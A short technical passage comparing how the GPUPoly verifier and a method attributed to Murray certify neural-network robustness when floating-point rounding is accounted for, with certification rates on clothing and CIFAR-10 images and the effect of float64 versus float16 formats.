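GPUPoly has the easier task of certifying a box inside Murray's Euclidean ball, but it loses almost all its certificates on two of the three networks. Part of the loss occurs because its float32 mode also does its own calculations in float32. When Murray ran those calculations in float64 and undercounted the network's rounding, which favours GPUPoly, GPUPoly still certified only 17.49% of the clothing images and 3.00% of the CIFAR-10 images.

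The effect of accounting for rounding depends heavily on the number format. Both tools lost no certificates for networks that run in float64, but neither could certify any image in float16, which has only 11 significant binary digits.
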